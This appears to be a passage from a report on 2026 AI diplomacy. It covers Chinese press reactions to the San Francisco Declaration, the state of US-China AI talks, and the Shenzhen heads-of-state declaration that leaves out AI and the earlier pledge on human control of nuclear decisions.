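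The state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* went further in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), which accuses the signatories of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". The declaration bans no trade, so it isn't a blockade. The fear behind the charge is more reasonable, because the signatories want stronger enforcement of their own controls on sensitive technology, and many of those controls are aimed at China. A commentary the newspaper published a day earlier, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), more accurately describes the declaration as a proposal for closer coordination.

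### Direct talks between the United States and China

The two governments were also trying to hold talks on AI. They had held their first official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 the governments planned new talks around a visit by Xi to the United States. On 19 August, the day of Lin's answer, the *South China Morning Post* reported in a headline that basic details of these talks were uncertain, according to a press list from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford.

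Talks between the US and China had made limited progress by November. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters in Paris that technical-level conversations with China were a work in progress and that the subject should come up at the next summit. This is a second-hand account, as Mchunu is a blogger who summarises foreign ministry briefings. It is unclear what the talks planned around Xi's visit produced, but Rubio's remarks suggest there was no finished agreement.

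Trump met Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, four days after the San Francisco signing. Their joint text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. It does not mention AI, and it promises a dialogue on nuclear risks without repeating the 2024 understanding about human control. These omissions reveal little about the bilateral talks, because the United States and China would have no obvious reason to include the results in a declaration with Russia.

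Neither the Shenzhen text nor Rubio's reported remarks mention the choice between Pax Silica and WAICO. The two governments may have preferred to keep the groupings separate from AI accidents or nuclear risks, which they can discuss as a shared danger. With the groupings, they are competing for the same third countries, and neither could give way without disappointing partners it had already signed up.
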